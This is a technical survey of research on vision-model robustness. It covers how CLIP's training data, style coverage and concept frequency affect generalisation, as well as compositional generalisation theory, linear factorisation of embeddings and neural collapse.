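Nguyen and colleagues tested whether combining several image collections makes a model more robust, as would be expected if varied images are what make it robust. They used images and captions from six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. When they trained CLIP models on each source, no source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while all six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2.

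They then mixed 7.5 million images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection of images from across the web. The line for the mixture lay between the lines for 15 million images from each source alone. Using all 30 million images did not change this, which is direct evidence that doubling the dataset's size did not matter. Varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

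The simple model predicts this dilution because training on a mixture gives a direction θ that is a weighted average of the two sources' directions. Suppose ordinary test images have a direction of 0° and sketches one of 60°, with equal noise. A training source at 10° has a slope of cos 50°/cos 10° = 0.65, and one at 30° has a slope of 1. If the two sources' directions have the same length, an equal mixture points to 20° and has a slope of cos 40°/cos 20° = 0.82. For classifiers with 84% accuracy on ordinary images, accuracy on sketches is then about 74% with the first source, 84% with the second and 79% with the mixture.

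In a linear model, mixing the training images is also equivalent to averaging the outputs of separately trained classifiers. The same was approximately true of real CLIP models, where averaging the outputs of one trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION gave results on the same line as a model trained on both. Nguyen and colleagues could use this to estimate the line for a mixture of three sources without training a model on that mixture. These averaging results support the linear model better than the dilution does, because they had already observed the dilution.

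According to a second theorem, if a robust classifier selects the training images that best fit its own direction, a new classifier trained on that selection will be more robust than one trained on all the images. The makers of LAION had done something similar when they used OpenAI's CLIP to discard images that matched their captions poorly. The theorem may explain why this worked, but only if CLIP was more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web images would have been, which Nguyen and colleagues had not tested.

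### Removing test-like images and removing whole styles

A collection of several hundred million web images may contain the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was also higher on sketches with a duplicate in its training data (up to 69%) than on sketches without any similar image there (35%). This observation doesn't establish that the duplicates raised accuracy, because popular drawings of familiar objects may be both easier to recognise and more likely to have copies on the web.

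The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the images that closely resembled the test sketches. They started with about 200 million LAION images, with duplicates already removed, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every training image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images, or about 4%, and left data no closer to the test than ImageNet itself. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score roughly 14%, so about 30 points of effective robustness remained.

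This result rules out copies of the test images as the main cause, but the pruned collection still contained millions of drawings. For a test sketch of a dog, pruning removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and perhaps quite different dogs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images, which keep the fine texture of real things, or renditions, which have flat or simplified textures. Using a classifier trained on these labels, they found that at least 6.4% of the pruned collection consisted of renditions, slightly less than the 7.9% before pruning. In ImageNet, the figure was at least 0.4%.

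They used the classifier to build LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural images, and trained CLIP on it and on two other sets of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds of image. The averages were as follows:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
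| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them. Putting 13 million renditions back restored that accuracy, with almost no loss on natural images. The second row is an important control, because LAION-Natural might differ from LAION in more than style. The loss was about equally large for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more natural images would close the gap. At the classifier's stated precision of 98%, about a million images in LAION-Natural may not have been natural, so accuracy without any renditions could be lower still.

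Removing test-like images from the training data shows whether a model needs to have seen something close to a particular test image, while removing a style shows whether it can recognise dogs in sketches when it has never seen any sketch. CLIP largely passes the first test and does badly on the second. The later paper's results conflict only with the broader reading of the earlier paper, that CLIP generalises to new styles, although the later paper describes them as a direct challenge to the earlier one. The pruning result still stands, and one explanation for it is that CLIP combines what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other things.

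Training on other styles can partly make up for a missing one. When Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP almost entirely on natural images, it classified 19.5% of sketches correctly. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but still no sketches, raised this to 30.1% with a training set of comparable size. A model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3%, so the other styles closed about 43% of the gap. They did not help with Quickdraw, a set of very crude doodles. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles with fewer of the units it used for other styles, which fits the idea that a network can only apply what it has learned to a new style if that style shares features with familiar ones. They did not intervene to increase this sharing, so the limited sharing may be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

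These results also explain why mixing training sources can dilute robustness. A model trained on both natural images and renditions is less robust to new renditions than one trained only on renditions, but far more robust than one trained without them. Adding a source helps if it supplies something the existing images lack, but each added image takes up part of the training that might have gone to a more useful image.

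However, style does not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as models trained on the full LAION dataset, which also includes renditions. Something about the web photographs must therefore explain the robustness on these three datasets. The photographs may show objects from more viewpoints and in more surroundings than ImageNet does, but these experiments did not vary viewpoint or surroundings.

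### Common and rare concepts

The training images also differ in how often they show each object. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts in five collections of images and captions. An image counted towards a concept only if the concept appeared in its caption and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. Across ten CLIP models, the accuracy for a concept followed a simple rule:

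accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training images of the concept)

If increasing the number of training images of a bird species from 100 to 1,000 raises accuracy by 10 points, the next 10 points require 10,000 images in total, or 9,000 more. More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare in the collections, so improving accuracy on most of them would require many more images. "Zero-shot" classification, the usual name for classifying without training on the benchmark's own images, is therefore misleading if it suggests that the model has never seen the objects.

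Common concepts also tend to have more training images that resemble the test images. To check whether this similarity explained the results, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell, but its relation with concept frequency remained. The same relation also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts.

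Udandarao and colleagues then collected 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, such as eggnog, wormsnake and tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap narrowed for larger models. Part of the gap may come from difficulty rather than rarity. A tropical kingbird would be hard to tell from related species even if photographs of it were common. Retraining a model with more images of the same concepts would separate the two causes, but they did not do this.

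The effect of frequency also depends on the training method. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that CLIP's accuracy follows class frequency less closely than that of an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the current batch, and in their experiments a batch of 1,024 images contained about 600 classes. When they gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about that of a CLIP model trained on template captions. More descriptive captions further reduced CLIP's dependence on frequency.

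The frequency of a concept in the training data cannot by itself explain robustness to style. A photograph and a sketch of a dog show the same concept, so the total number of dog images cannot explain why a model recognises one and not the other. Explaining that would require counting dogs separately in each style.

### Testing current models

The deletion experiments were possible because LAION is public. The developers of many recent vision-language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which test images or styles are new to those models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that leaked data often compromise such tests of large pretrained models. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained open models on benchmark images and found that existing methods for detecting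 this contamination either failed or gave inconsistent results. Their own method is to change the content of the test images and look for models that fail on the changed versions.

Comparing finished models can still be informative. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested four CLIP models that it describes as identical in architecture but trained on different datasets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were all low, between 6.3% and 9.5%, but the models differed much more under changes of hue and brightness. This pattern would be expected if all four datasets contained many renditions. But different organisations trained the models, so other parts of the training may have differed too.

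High scores on ImageNet-R are no longer good evidence of robustness to unfamiliar images, because art and drawings are common in web training data. Medical scans, charts, screenshots and photographs taken in unusual light may be harder tests. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that models that score well on everyday photographs may still perform much worse on such images.

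### What it means for data to determine robustness

The claim that data determine robustness is well supported if it means that, on natural shifts, changing the training images moves models further from the ImageNet line than the other changes researchers have tried. This claim would be false if models trained on the same images with different objectives, captions or architectures ended up as far apart as models trained on different images. Testing this should involve several training runs and several kinds of shift. The stronger claim that only the images matter already conflicts with experiments by Kempf and colleagues, in which CLIP outperformed classifiers.

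The training data also fail to explain robustness to some artificial corruptions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared networks with many of their weights removed. Some methods of removing weights made networks more robust to fine-grained noise, although all the networks had learned from the same photographs.

The looser claim that "the data" explain robustness is hard to test, because "the data" can mean style, viewpoint, similarity to the test, caption quality or the frequency of objects, and after any result somebody can name a property that fits. The experiments with renditions are the most convincing because researchers changed one specified property and measured the effect on robustness. They could do the same for ObjectNet by sorting web photographs by viewpoint, training networks on sets that differ only in viewpoint, and stating beforehand how much the accuracy should change.

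So far, theory helps little with such a forecast. The straight line and the effect of mixing follow from the model by Nguyen and colleagues, but only for two classes and a linear classifier. Nobody knows how to measure the model's central quantity, the direction θ of a dataset, from a collection of photographs, so finding the slope for a new source still requires training models on it. The model also has no separate styles or concepts, so it cannot be used to calculate how many sketches a network needs or to explain why accuracy should grow with the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

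## Recognising familiar parts in new combinations

CLIP may recognise some sketches by combining a familiar object with a familiar style. Compositional generalisation is the ability to recognise familiar parts in new combinations, and researchers usually study it on a grid.

Suppose the rows of a grid are colours and the columns are shapes. The training images show red circles, red squares and blue circles, but no blue squares. A network generalises compositionally if it correctly names both the colour and the shape of a blue square. Training must include at least one cell from every row and every column, and the test uses the cells left out of training.

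Interpolation means handling a new value of one property that lies between familiar values, such as a medium-sized circle after small and large ones. Robustness to a new style means handling a value outside the familiar range, such as a sketch for a network that has seen only photographs. In the blue square, both values are familiar and only the pairing is new. Which kind of test an image provides depends on what the network has already seen. A sketch of a dog is a new combination for a network that has seen sketches of cats, but a new style for one that has never seen a sketch.

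### Combinations missing from web data

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) charted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. Most of the possible pairs did not occur, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. Some missing pairs, such as "electric cheese", do no harm because few people need a network to recognise them, but collecting more images cannot supply all the others. A thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives make a million pairs, and adding a second adjective makes about 500 million combinations, more than the number of images in the collection.

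These gaps matter only if a model must have seen a combination to recognise it. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this for combinations of objects. They used two standard sets of captioned photographs and CLIP models trained on five collections of 3 million to 400 million images. For each model, they kept the test examples whose objects had all appeared in its training data, but never all together. Between 17% and 44% of the captions met this condition. Given a caption, the model succeeded if the matching photograph was among its first ten choices.

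The models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, and slightly worse when they had to find the caption for a photograph instead. Their success depended on how often the individual objects had appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the counts f₁ to fₙ of the n objects with the geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appears in 10,000 training images and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 1,000. Doubling this mean takes 30,000 more images of the common object but only 300 more of the rare one, because either count must quadruple. Success rose steadily with the mean in all the models, until the best ones approached the maximum. Udandarao and colleagues had found a similar dependence on frequency for single concepts.

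Some of these combinations may have been less new than they seem. The researchers counted objects by the same method as Udandarao and colleagues, which leaves out any object that the caption does not mention. A dog and an umbrella could therefore have appeared together in many training images whose captions mentioned only the dog. In examples with three objects, each pair may already have been familiar. The task is also fairly easy, because a model can find a photograph of a dog with an umbrella by detecting each object separately. Wiedemer and colleagues expect similar results for the colour and shape of a single object, but are less confident about scenes in which several objects each have their own attributes.

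### More images or more combinations

Researchers can't control which combinations appear on the web, so Uselis and colleagues built small datasets in which they could. Each of two concepts, such as colour and shape, has n values, and each value appears in k training combinations. The network sees nk combinations and has to generalise to the other n(n − k). With n = 10 and k = 2, it trains on 20 pairs and has to generalise to 80. In a grid with one concept's values as rows and the other's as columns, the training pairs lie on neighbouring diagonals that wrap around at the edges, so every value is equally common. Each pair appears in many images that differ in other ways, such as position.

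The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on several kinds of image, including coloured handwritten digits and simple three-dimensional objects. The network had a separate linear output for each concept. To show the network's best performance, they chose the stage of training with the highest test accuracy, so the published figures are optimistic.

With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was almost perfect on the six pairs it had seen. On the other three, its accuracy in naming coloured digits fell by around 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on one concept fell much less, by between 3% (the orientation of abstract figures) and 17% (the colour of three-dimensional objects). This is consistent with the network learning the easier concept and partly using it as a shortcut to the harder one.

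Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of quantity by training networks on up to four times as many images of the same pairs. Accuracy on new pairs still fell by 60% to 80%. But they used n = 3 and k = 1, so every digit had exactly one colour. A network that classifies digits by their colour fits such data perfectly, and more images of the same pairs cannot correct this. A fairer test used k = 2 and photographs of real objects that varied in shape and colour. More images of the same pairs did not help in that test either.

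Training on more combinations did improve accuracy on new ones. On coloured digits, the ResNet-50 reached 66.0% on new pairs after seeing four colours per digit and 95.1% after seeing eight. A ViT reached 71.0% and 94.5%. Both training sets had 60,000 images, so the amount of data cannot explain the gain, although the second test also had fewer unseen pairs. Increasing the number of values n also improved accuracy when k stayed the same, even though the network then saw a smaller share of the grid.

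### Linear factorisation

Uselis and colleagues then examined how the trained networks represented the pairs. A set of embeddings is linearly factored if each one is the sum of one vector per concept:

u(colour, shape) = u(colour) + u(shape)

The embedding of an unseen pair then follows from three seen ones:

u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) + u(red, square) − u(red, circle)

On the right, the vectors for "red" and "circle" cancel, leaving those for "blue" and "square". If the red circle is at (1, 1), the blue circle at (4, 1) and the red square at (1, 3), the blue square must be at (4, 3), so the four embeddings form a parallelogram.

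Real embeddings are only approximately additive, so researchers measure the fit by

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the predicted sums) / (squared distances from the overall mean)

A value of 1 means that the sums reproduce every embedding exactly. As the networks saw more of the grid, their features went through three phases:

| Share of pairs seen | Concepts readable by a probe trained on all pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Additive structure |
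|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Less than 80% | Chance | Embeddings entangled |
| About 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | Beginning to form |
| Over 75% | 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | R² over 0.8 |

The boundaries are approximate, and the paper's summary starts the second phase at 10%. In that phase, the embeddings contain both concepts, but a readout learned from the seen pairs often fails on new pairs. A probe trained on every pair can therefore overstate how well a network generalises.

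Additive structure and accuracy rise together, but this does not show that one causes the other, because more varied training data could increase both. Testing whether additive structure improves accuracy would require training networks on the same pairs, with and without a penalty for departing from additivity.

If the structure is perfect, very few combinations are enough. Uselis and colleagues prove that two per value suffice when the concept vectors point in sufficiently independent directions. Their proof uses a particular arrangement. With the colours and shapes both numbered from 1 to 10, the seen pairs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on to (10, 10), together with (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on to (9, 10), and finally (10, 1). One can then reach any unseen pair by a chain of additions and subtractions, for example

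u(1, 4) = u(1, 2) − u(2, 2) + u(2, 3) − u(3, 3) + u(3, 4)

With ten values, some pairs need a chain of nine terms. In a real network, each term has its own error, so the errors can accumulate.

Seeing each value in two combinations is not always enough. Suppose a network sees red and blue only as circles and squares, and green and yellow only as triangles and stars, so that every value occurs twice. Adding a vector to "red" and "blue" and subtracting it from "circle" and "square" leaves the sum for every seen pair unchanged. But it changes the prediction for a red triangle, so the data do not determine that prediction. The seen pairs must link all the values together. For ten colours and ten shapes, nineteen well-chosen pairs can do this, one fewer than the proof uses.

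The proof constructs a classifier by solving these equations. It does not guarantee that ordinary training would find the same one.

### DINO and CLIP on unseen pairs

Uselis and colleagues applied this construction to frozen pretrained models, using two combinations per value. On every dataset, the best model recognised at least one of the concepts in new pairs with over 90% accuracy, but no model was perfect on everything. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on properties such as shape, size and orientation.

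They also trained ordinary probes on the seen pairs. The following results are for abstract figures with 14 shapes and 14 colours. The first number in each cell is the accuracy of a linear probe on new pairs, and the second is that of a small network with two hidden layers:

| Frozen model | 25% of pairs seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
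| ResNet-50 trained with DINO | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
| Large ViT from the DINO family | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| Large ViT trained as CLIP | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

Pretraining helped, since all the pretrained models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. But they still needed most of the grid to become reliable, and even then the linear probes missed at least 14% of the test pairs. These pairs were new to the probes, but similar ones may have appeared in the encoders' pretraining data. If so, the results overstate how well the encoders handle new combinations.

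This seems to conflict with CLIP's success on new combinations of objects, but the two studies differ in three ways. A dog and an umbrella occupy different parts of a photograph, while a figure's colour and shape occupy the same part. Dogs have probably also appeared with hundreds of other objects on the web, which corresponds to a large k. The studies also used different tasks, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

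### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Perfect additive structure, with the right seen pairs, is sufficient for compositional generalisation but may not be necessary. In 2023, Wiedemer and colleagues found other sufficient conditions, on how the images are generated and how the network is built. The images must come from a differentiable rendering process, meaning that small changes in the underlying factors change the image smoothly, and the training images must cover those factors adequately. The network must also combine its parts in a restricted way. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, point out that such restrictions can guarantee success but limit the network to learning a narrow range of tasks. One example is a network that can only add up one value per component. CLIP has no such restriction, and nobody can check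 whether web photographs meet the conditions on the data, so this theory neither predicts nor rules out CLIP's success.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked the opposite question: if a model does generalise to every combination, what must its embeddings look like? They consider a frozen encoder and a linear readout trained on part of the grid, and they set three requirements:

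- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the embedding space must lead the readout to name that combination.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted part of the grid must classify the whole grid correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted parts must give the same probabilities for every input.

Divisibility requires an embedding to have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. For example, three concepts with two values each make eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. Transferability already implies divisibility, so divisibility adds no further constraint to the other two requirements.

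The main theorem covers concepts with two values and a linear readout trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy. It shows that the embeddings must be linearly factored, and that changes in different concepts must be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. With two colours and two shapes, the permitted training sets are any three of the four combinations, and the argument runs as follows:

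1. Gradient descent settles on the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin.
2. If the training set contains a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, the blue circle is the only blue example, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the colour margin.
3. Other training sets make each of the remaining combinations the only example of its colour. Stability requires the same colour boundary every time, so all four embeddings lie on the edges of the margin.
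4. The widest margin is at right angles to the shortest line between the classes. Together with the same facts about shape, this implies that the shortest line from the blue circle to the red examples ends exactly at the red circle.
5. Changing red to blue therefore moves circles and squares by the same amount in the same direction, straight across the colour boundary. The four embeddings form a rectangle.

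Conversely, if the embeddings in this setting are additive and orthogonal, a readout trained on any permitted set generalises to the whole grid and is stable.

### How much depends on the premises

Without stability, the conclusion no longer follows. Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings from which linear readouts identify every combination perfectly, although R² is only 0.32 in one case and 0.53 in another. Moving an embedding within the region for its combination destroys the additive structure without changing any answer. Some of these embeddings lie very close to a boundary, so a small change to the image could produce an error.

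This is a good reason to want some stability, but the theorem requires identical probabilities for every input. Two readouts could classify every image correctly and still differ slightly in confidence, so a model can be useful without meeting this requirement. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions. The theorem does not determine how far the embeddings of a nearly stable model may depart from a rectangle, and will not until an approximate version is proved.

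The assumption of a linear readout is better justified, because CLIP classifies images this way and a sufficiently flexible readout could memorise arbitrary pairs. But it means the theorem constrains only the features that reach the network's final linear layer. Any non-linear layers before that count as part of the encoder. In the earlier tests with 93% of the pairs, replacing the linear probe with a small network raised the accuracy of the large DINO model from 86% to 95%. An embedding can therefore support better generalisation than its linear structure suggests.

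Transferability is also a strict condition because it requires perfect accuracy from every permitted training set. No model in these studies achieves that, so the theorem describes an ideal and does not directly constrain CLIP or DINO. The theorem also covers only retraining of the readout, whereas developers train an encoder once on a single, uneven dataset.

Another limitation is that a list of concepts does not record which attribute belongs to which object. If an embedding were just the sum of its concepts, a red circle beside a blue square would have the same embedding as a blue circle beside a red square. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out such relations. Their result therefore concerns only recognising the parts of a scene. Perfectly additive structure could even make it harder to tell how those parts belong together.

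### Evidence from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

In 2026, Uselis and colleagues measured the predicted structure in about 30 models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. The test images showed simple figures, photographed objects and computer-generated animals, with four to seven concepts per dataset. Many concepts had more than two values, so the researchers tested a natural extension of their proven result. They kept only the embedding directions that linear probes used to identify the concepts, then rescaled them to have equal variance so that a few strong directions could not dominate the score.

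On this measure, the pretrained models had an R² between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network with random weights had an R² between 0.12 and 0.42. The pretrained models scored higher on every dataset. This comparison is more informative than the absolute scores, because in one of the paper's artificial examples, an embedding with no information about one of its two concepts still had an R² of 0.564 after rescaling.

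Models with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations in all three datasets. This held whether the probes were trained on 0.1% or 99.9% of the combinations, although the trend flattened where accuracy was close to 100%. A similar pattern appeared when CLIP-style text prompts replaced the trained probes, in tests that included images of unusual adjective-noun pairings.

The correlation fits the theory, but it has other possible explanations. Larger models with better training data may score higher on both measures. The two measures are also linked, because R² is calculated in the directions that the probes use. For the same encoder, R² rose when the probes had more training data, so it partly reflects the quality of the probes. Probes made from text prompts avoid this problem because they aren't trained on the test dataset, but the models still differ in size and training data.

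To test orthogonality, the researchers averaged the absolute cosine between directions, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for parallel directions. The average was about 0.09 to 0.12 between different concepts, compared with 0.32 in the random network, and 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same concept. Training evidently brings the directions for different concepts closer to right angles. But even randomly chosen directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with hundreds of dimensions, with an average of about 0.03 for 768 dimensions, so near-orthogonality is weaker evidence for the theory than it may appear.

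### Failure despite compositional structure

Even a well-structured representation can lead to errors if the rest of the network uses it badly. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied this with kernel models, which base their predictions on how similar a new input is to each training example:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K measures similarity and training sets the weights aᵢ. Very wide networks that stay close to their linear approximation behave like this. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

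They proved that such a model can fit any training set, but that its answers take a restricted form. For a colour and shape that it has seen together, the answer is

f = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape)

For an unseen pair, the pair term is missing, so the model can only add a value for the colour to a value for the shape. This causes the first failure, which the paper calls memorisation leak. The model learns the correct rule but also stores part of the training answers in the pair terms, and that part is unavailable for new pairs.

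An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose red and circle each have a value of −1, blue and square each have a value of 1, and a model has to add an object's colour and shape values. The model has one weight for each colour, each shape and each colour-shape pair, and training finds the weights that fit the examples and have the smallest sum of squares. The examples are a red circle (−2), a red square (0) and a blue circle (0). The correct answer for a blue square is 2, which the model would give if it had no pair weights. It gives 0.57 instead because it has stored −0.86 of the red circle's −2 in the weight for that pair.

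The second failure, shortcut bias, arises when one component happens to coincide with the right answer in the training data. Suppose the same kind of model has to label five warm colours −1 and five cold colours 1, whatever the shape. The training data contain each warm colour as a circle, each cold colour as a square, and one of the cold colours also as a circle. The model fits all eleven examples but outputs 0.33 for a warm square, which has the wrong sign. Five examples have strengthened the weight for "square", but only one has strengthened the weight for each warm colour. Without pair weights, the cold circle would correct this, because it links the two halves of the grid and leaves −1 as the only possible answer for a warm square. With pair weights, the model can store the cold circle as an exception.

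Lippl and Stachenfeld report that their theory also captures how CNNs, residual networks and ViTs behave on such tasks. It helps explain why a representation with separate directions for colour and shape does not guarantee success, and why the balance of combinations in the training data still matters. It does not account for every failure. Only a flexible readout can use pair terms, yet the flexible probes on DINO and CLIP were usually more accurate than the linear ones. Their remaining errors may have come more from imperfect structure in the embeddings than from pair terms.

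These kernel models cannot solve some tasks even with perfectly balanced data. Suppose a model has to decide whether two objects belong to the same group, where A and C form one group and D and F another. Its score for a pair it has not seen can only be the sum of a value for the first object and a value for the second. The scores for the matching pairs A–C and D–F then have the same total as those for the mismatched pairs A–F and D–C, because both totals contain the same four values. The model therefore cannot score both matching pairs higher than both mismatched ones. The proof assumes a fixed representation, so this limit may not apply to a network that changes its features during training.

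## What the training objective forces a representation to become

For networks that do change their features during training, theorists have asked what the embeddings must look like once the objective is minimized. For classifiers, they have reached two answers that seem to contradict each other. Work on neural collapse finds that all training images of a class end up with the same embedding. Identifiability theorems state that embeddings preserve the factors behind each image, such as an object's size and position, which vary within a class.

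### Neural collapse

A classifier often labels all its training images correctly long before training ends, and further training mainly makes it more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured last-layer embeddings during this late phase, using three architectures and seven datasets. The embeddings approached an arrangement with four properties:

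- All training images of a class have the same embedding, the class mean.
- Seen from their common centre, the class means are equally long and equally far apart, with the largest angles possible.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The classifier chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle follows from a short calculation. Take K class means of length 1 that add up to zero, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two. The squared length of their sum is

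K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

A squared length cannot be negative, so no arrangement of K such vectors has a lower average cosine. The angle between any two of them is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten and just over 90 for a thousand. It is the same for every pair of classes, however similar they are, so in a fully collapsed ImageNet classifier two breeds of terrier would be as far apart as a terrier and an airliner.

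Researchers measure the first property by the ratio

(average squared distance of embeddings from their class mean) / (average squared distance of class means from the overall mean)

which is zero when collapse is complete.

### Why collapse is optimal when embeddings are free

Theorists first explained collapse with the unconstrained features model, which leaves out most of the network. It treats the embedding of each training image as a list of numbers that the optimiser can choose freely, as if the earlier layers could turn any image into any vector. In a common version, the objective is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared lengths of the embeddings and of the classifier's weight vectors. The optimum then follows in three steps:

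1. Replace all the embeddings of a class with their mean. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the embedding, so its average cannot rise. The length penalty falls unless the embeddings were already identical, so at the optimum they must be.
2. The margin of class k over class j is (wₖ − wⱼ) · hₖ, where w is a weight vector and h a class mean. For a given total squared length, the sum of all the margins is largest when each weight vector points along its class mean and the means add up to zero.
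3. Cross-entropy punishes a small margin more than it rewards an equally large one, so the best solution makes all margins equal, which makes the angles equal too.

With three classes and vectors of length 1, spacing the vectors 120 degrees apart makes every margin 1 − cos 120° = 1.5. If the vectors point to 0, 90 and 180 degrees instead, the margins are 1 or 2 and average only 1.33.

This argument does not involve the images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) that the model therefore predicts collapse whatever the images look like, and that an earlier experiment with random labels supported this prediction.

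### Proofs for whole networks

In a real network, the earlier layers compute the embeddings from pixels, and some arrangements of embeddings may need much larger weights than others. A penalty on the length of the embeddings does not account for this difference, so two later proofs deal with the whole network.

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gave the first proof of neural collapse for gradient descent on all the layers together. They used squared error and weight decay, a penalty on the squares of all the weights, in networks that end with at least two linear layers. Training first makes the outputs for all images of a class nearly equal, so their embeddings can differ only in directions that the last layer ignores. Weight decay balances the last two layers, so the second-to-last layer produces almost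 nothing in those directions, which leaves very little variation within the class.

The angles between class means depend on how unevenly the last layer stretches different directions. If the final linear layers together stretch one direction 16 times as much as another, balance divides this ratio equally among them, so each layer has a ratio of 4 if there are two layers and 2 if there are four. With more linear layers, each layer's ratio approaches 1 and the class means approach right angles. Subtracting the overall mean from vectors at right angles gives the same geometry as before.

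These networks are unusual because their first layer needs at least as many units as there are training images (50,000 for CIFAR-10) and they end with several purely linear layers, which few classifiers do. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) studied more familiar architectures in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They proved that as regularized ResNets and transformers get deeper, their best possible weights produce embeddings ever closer to the optimum of the unconstrained features model.

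A rough calculation suggests why depth helps. Suppose L blocks must together move an embedding by a distance of 1, so each contributes 1/L. If each block has one layer of weights, its penalty is about (1/L)², and the total is L × (1/L)² = 1/L. A deep enough network can therefore arrange its embeddings with almost no penalty. If each block has two layers whose weights multiply, as in a standard transformer, each weight must be about √(1/L), and the total penalty stays near 2 at any depth. In that case, the theorem requires a weaker penalty in deeper networks.

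Súkeník and colleagues also trained ResNets and ViTs of different depths and found more collapse in the deeper ones, as they had predicted. Their theorem describes the best weights but does not show that training finds them. Jacot and colleagues' proof covers the training process, but only for networks that few people use.

### Does collapse explain test accuracy?

Papyan and colleagues suggested that neural collapse improves generalisation. In their measurements, test accuracy usually rose a little during the late phase of training but fell for a ResNet and a DenseNet (another type of CNN) on ImageNet.

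Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that nearly all the evidence came from training images. They trained CNNs on five datasets and found that the collapse ratio approached zero on many of the training sets but on none of the test sets. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the ratio fell on test images and rose on training images. This rise may partly reflect limited training time, since a larger set takes longer to fit.

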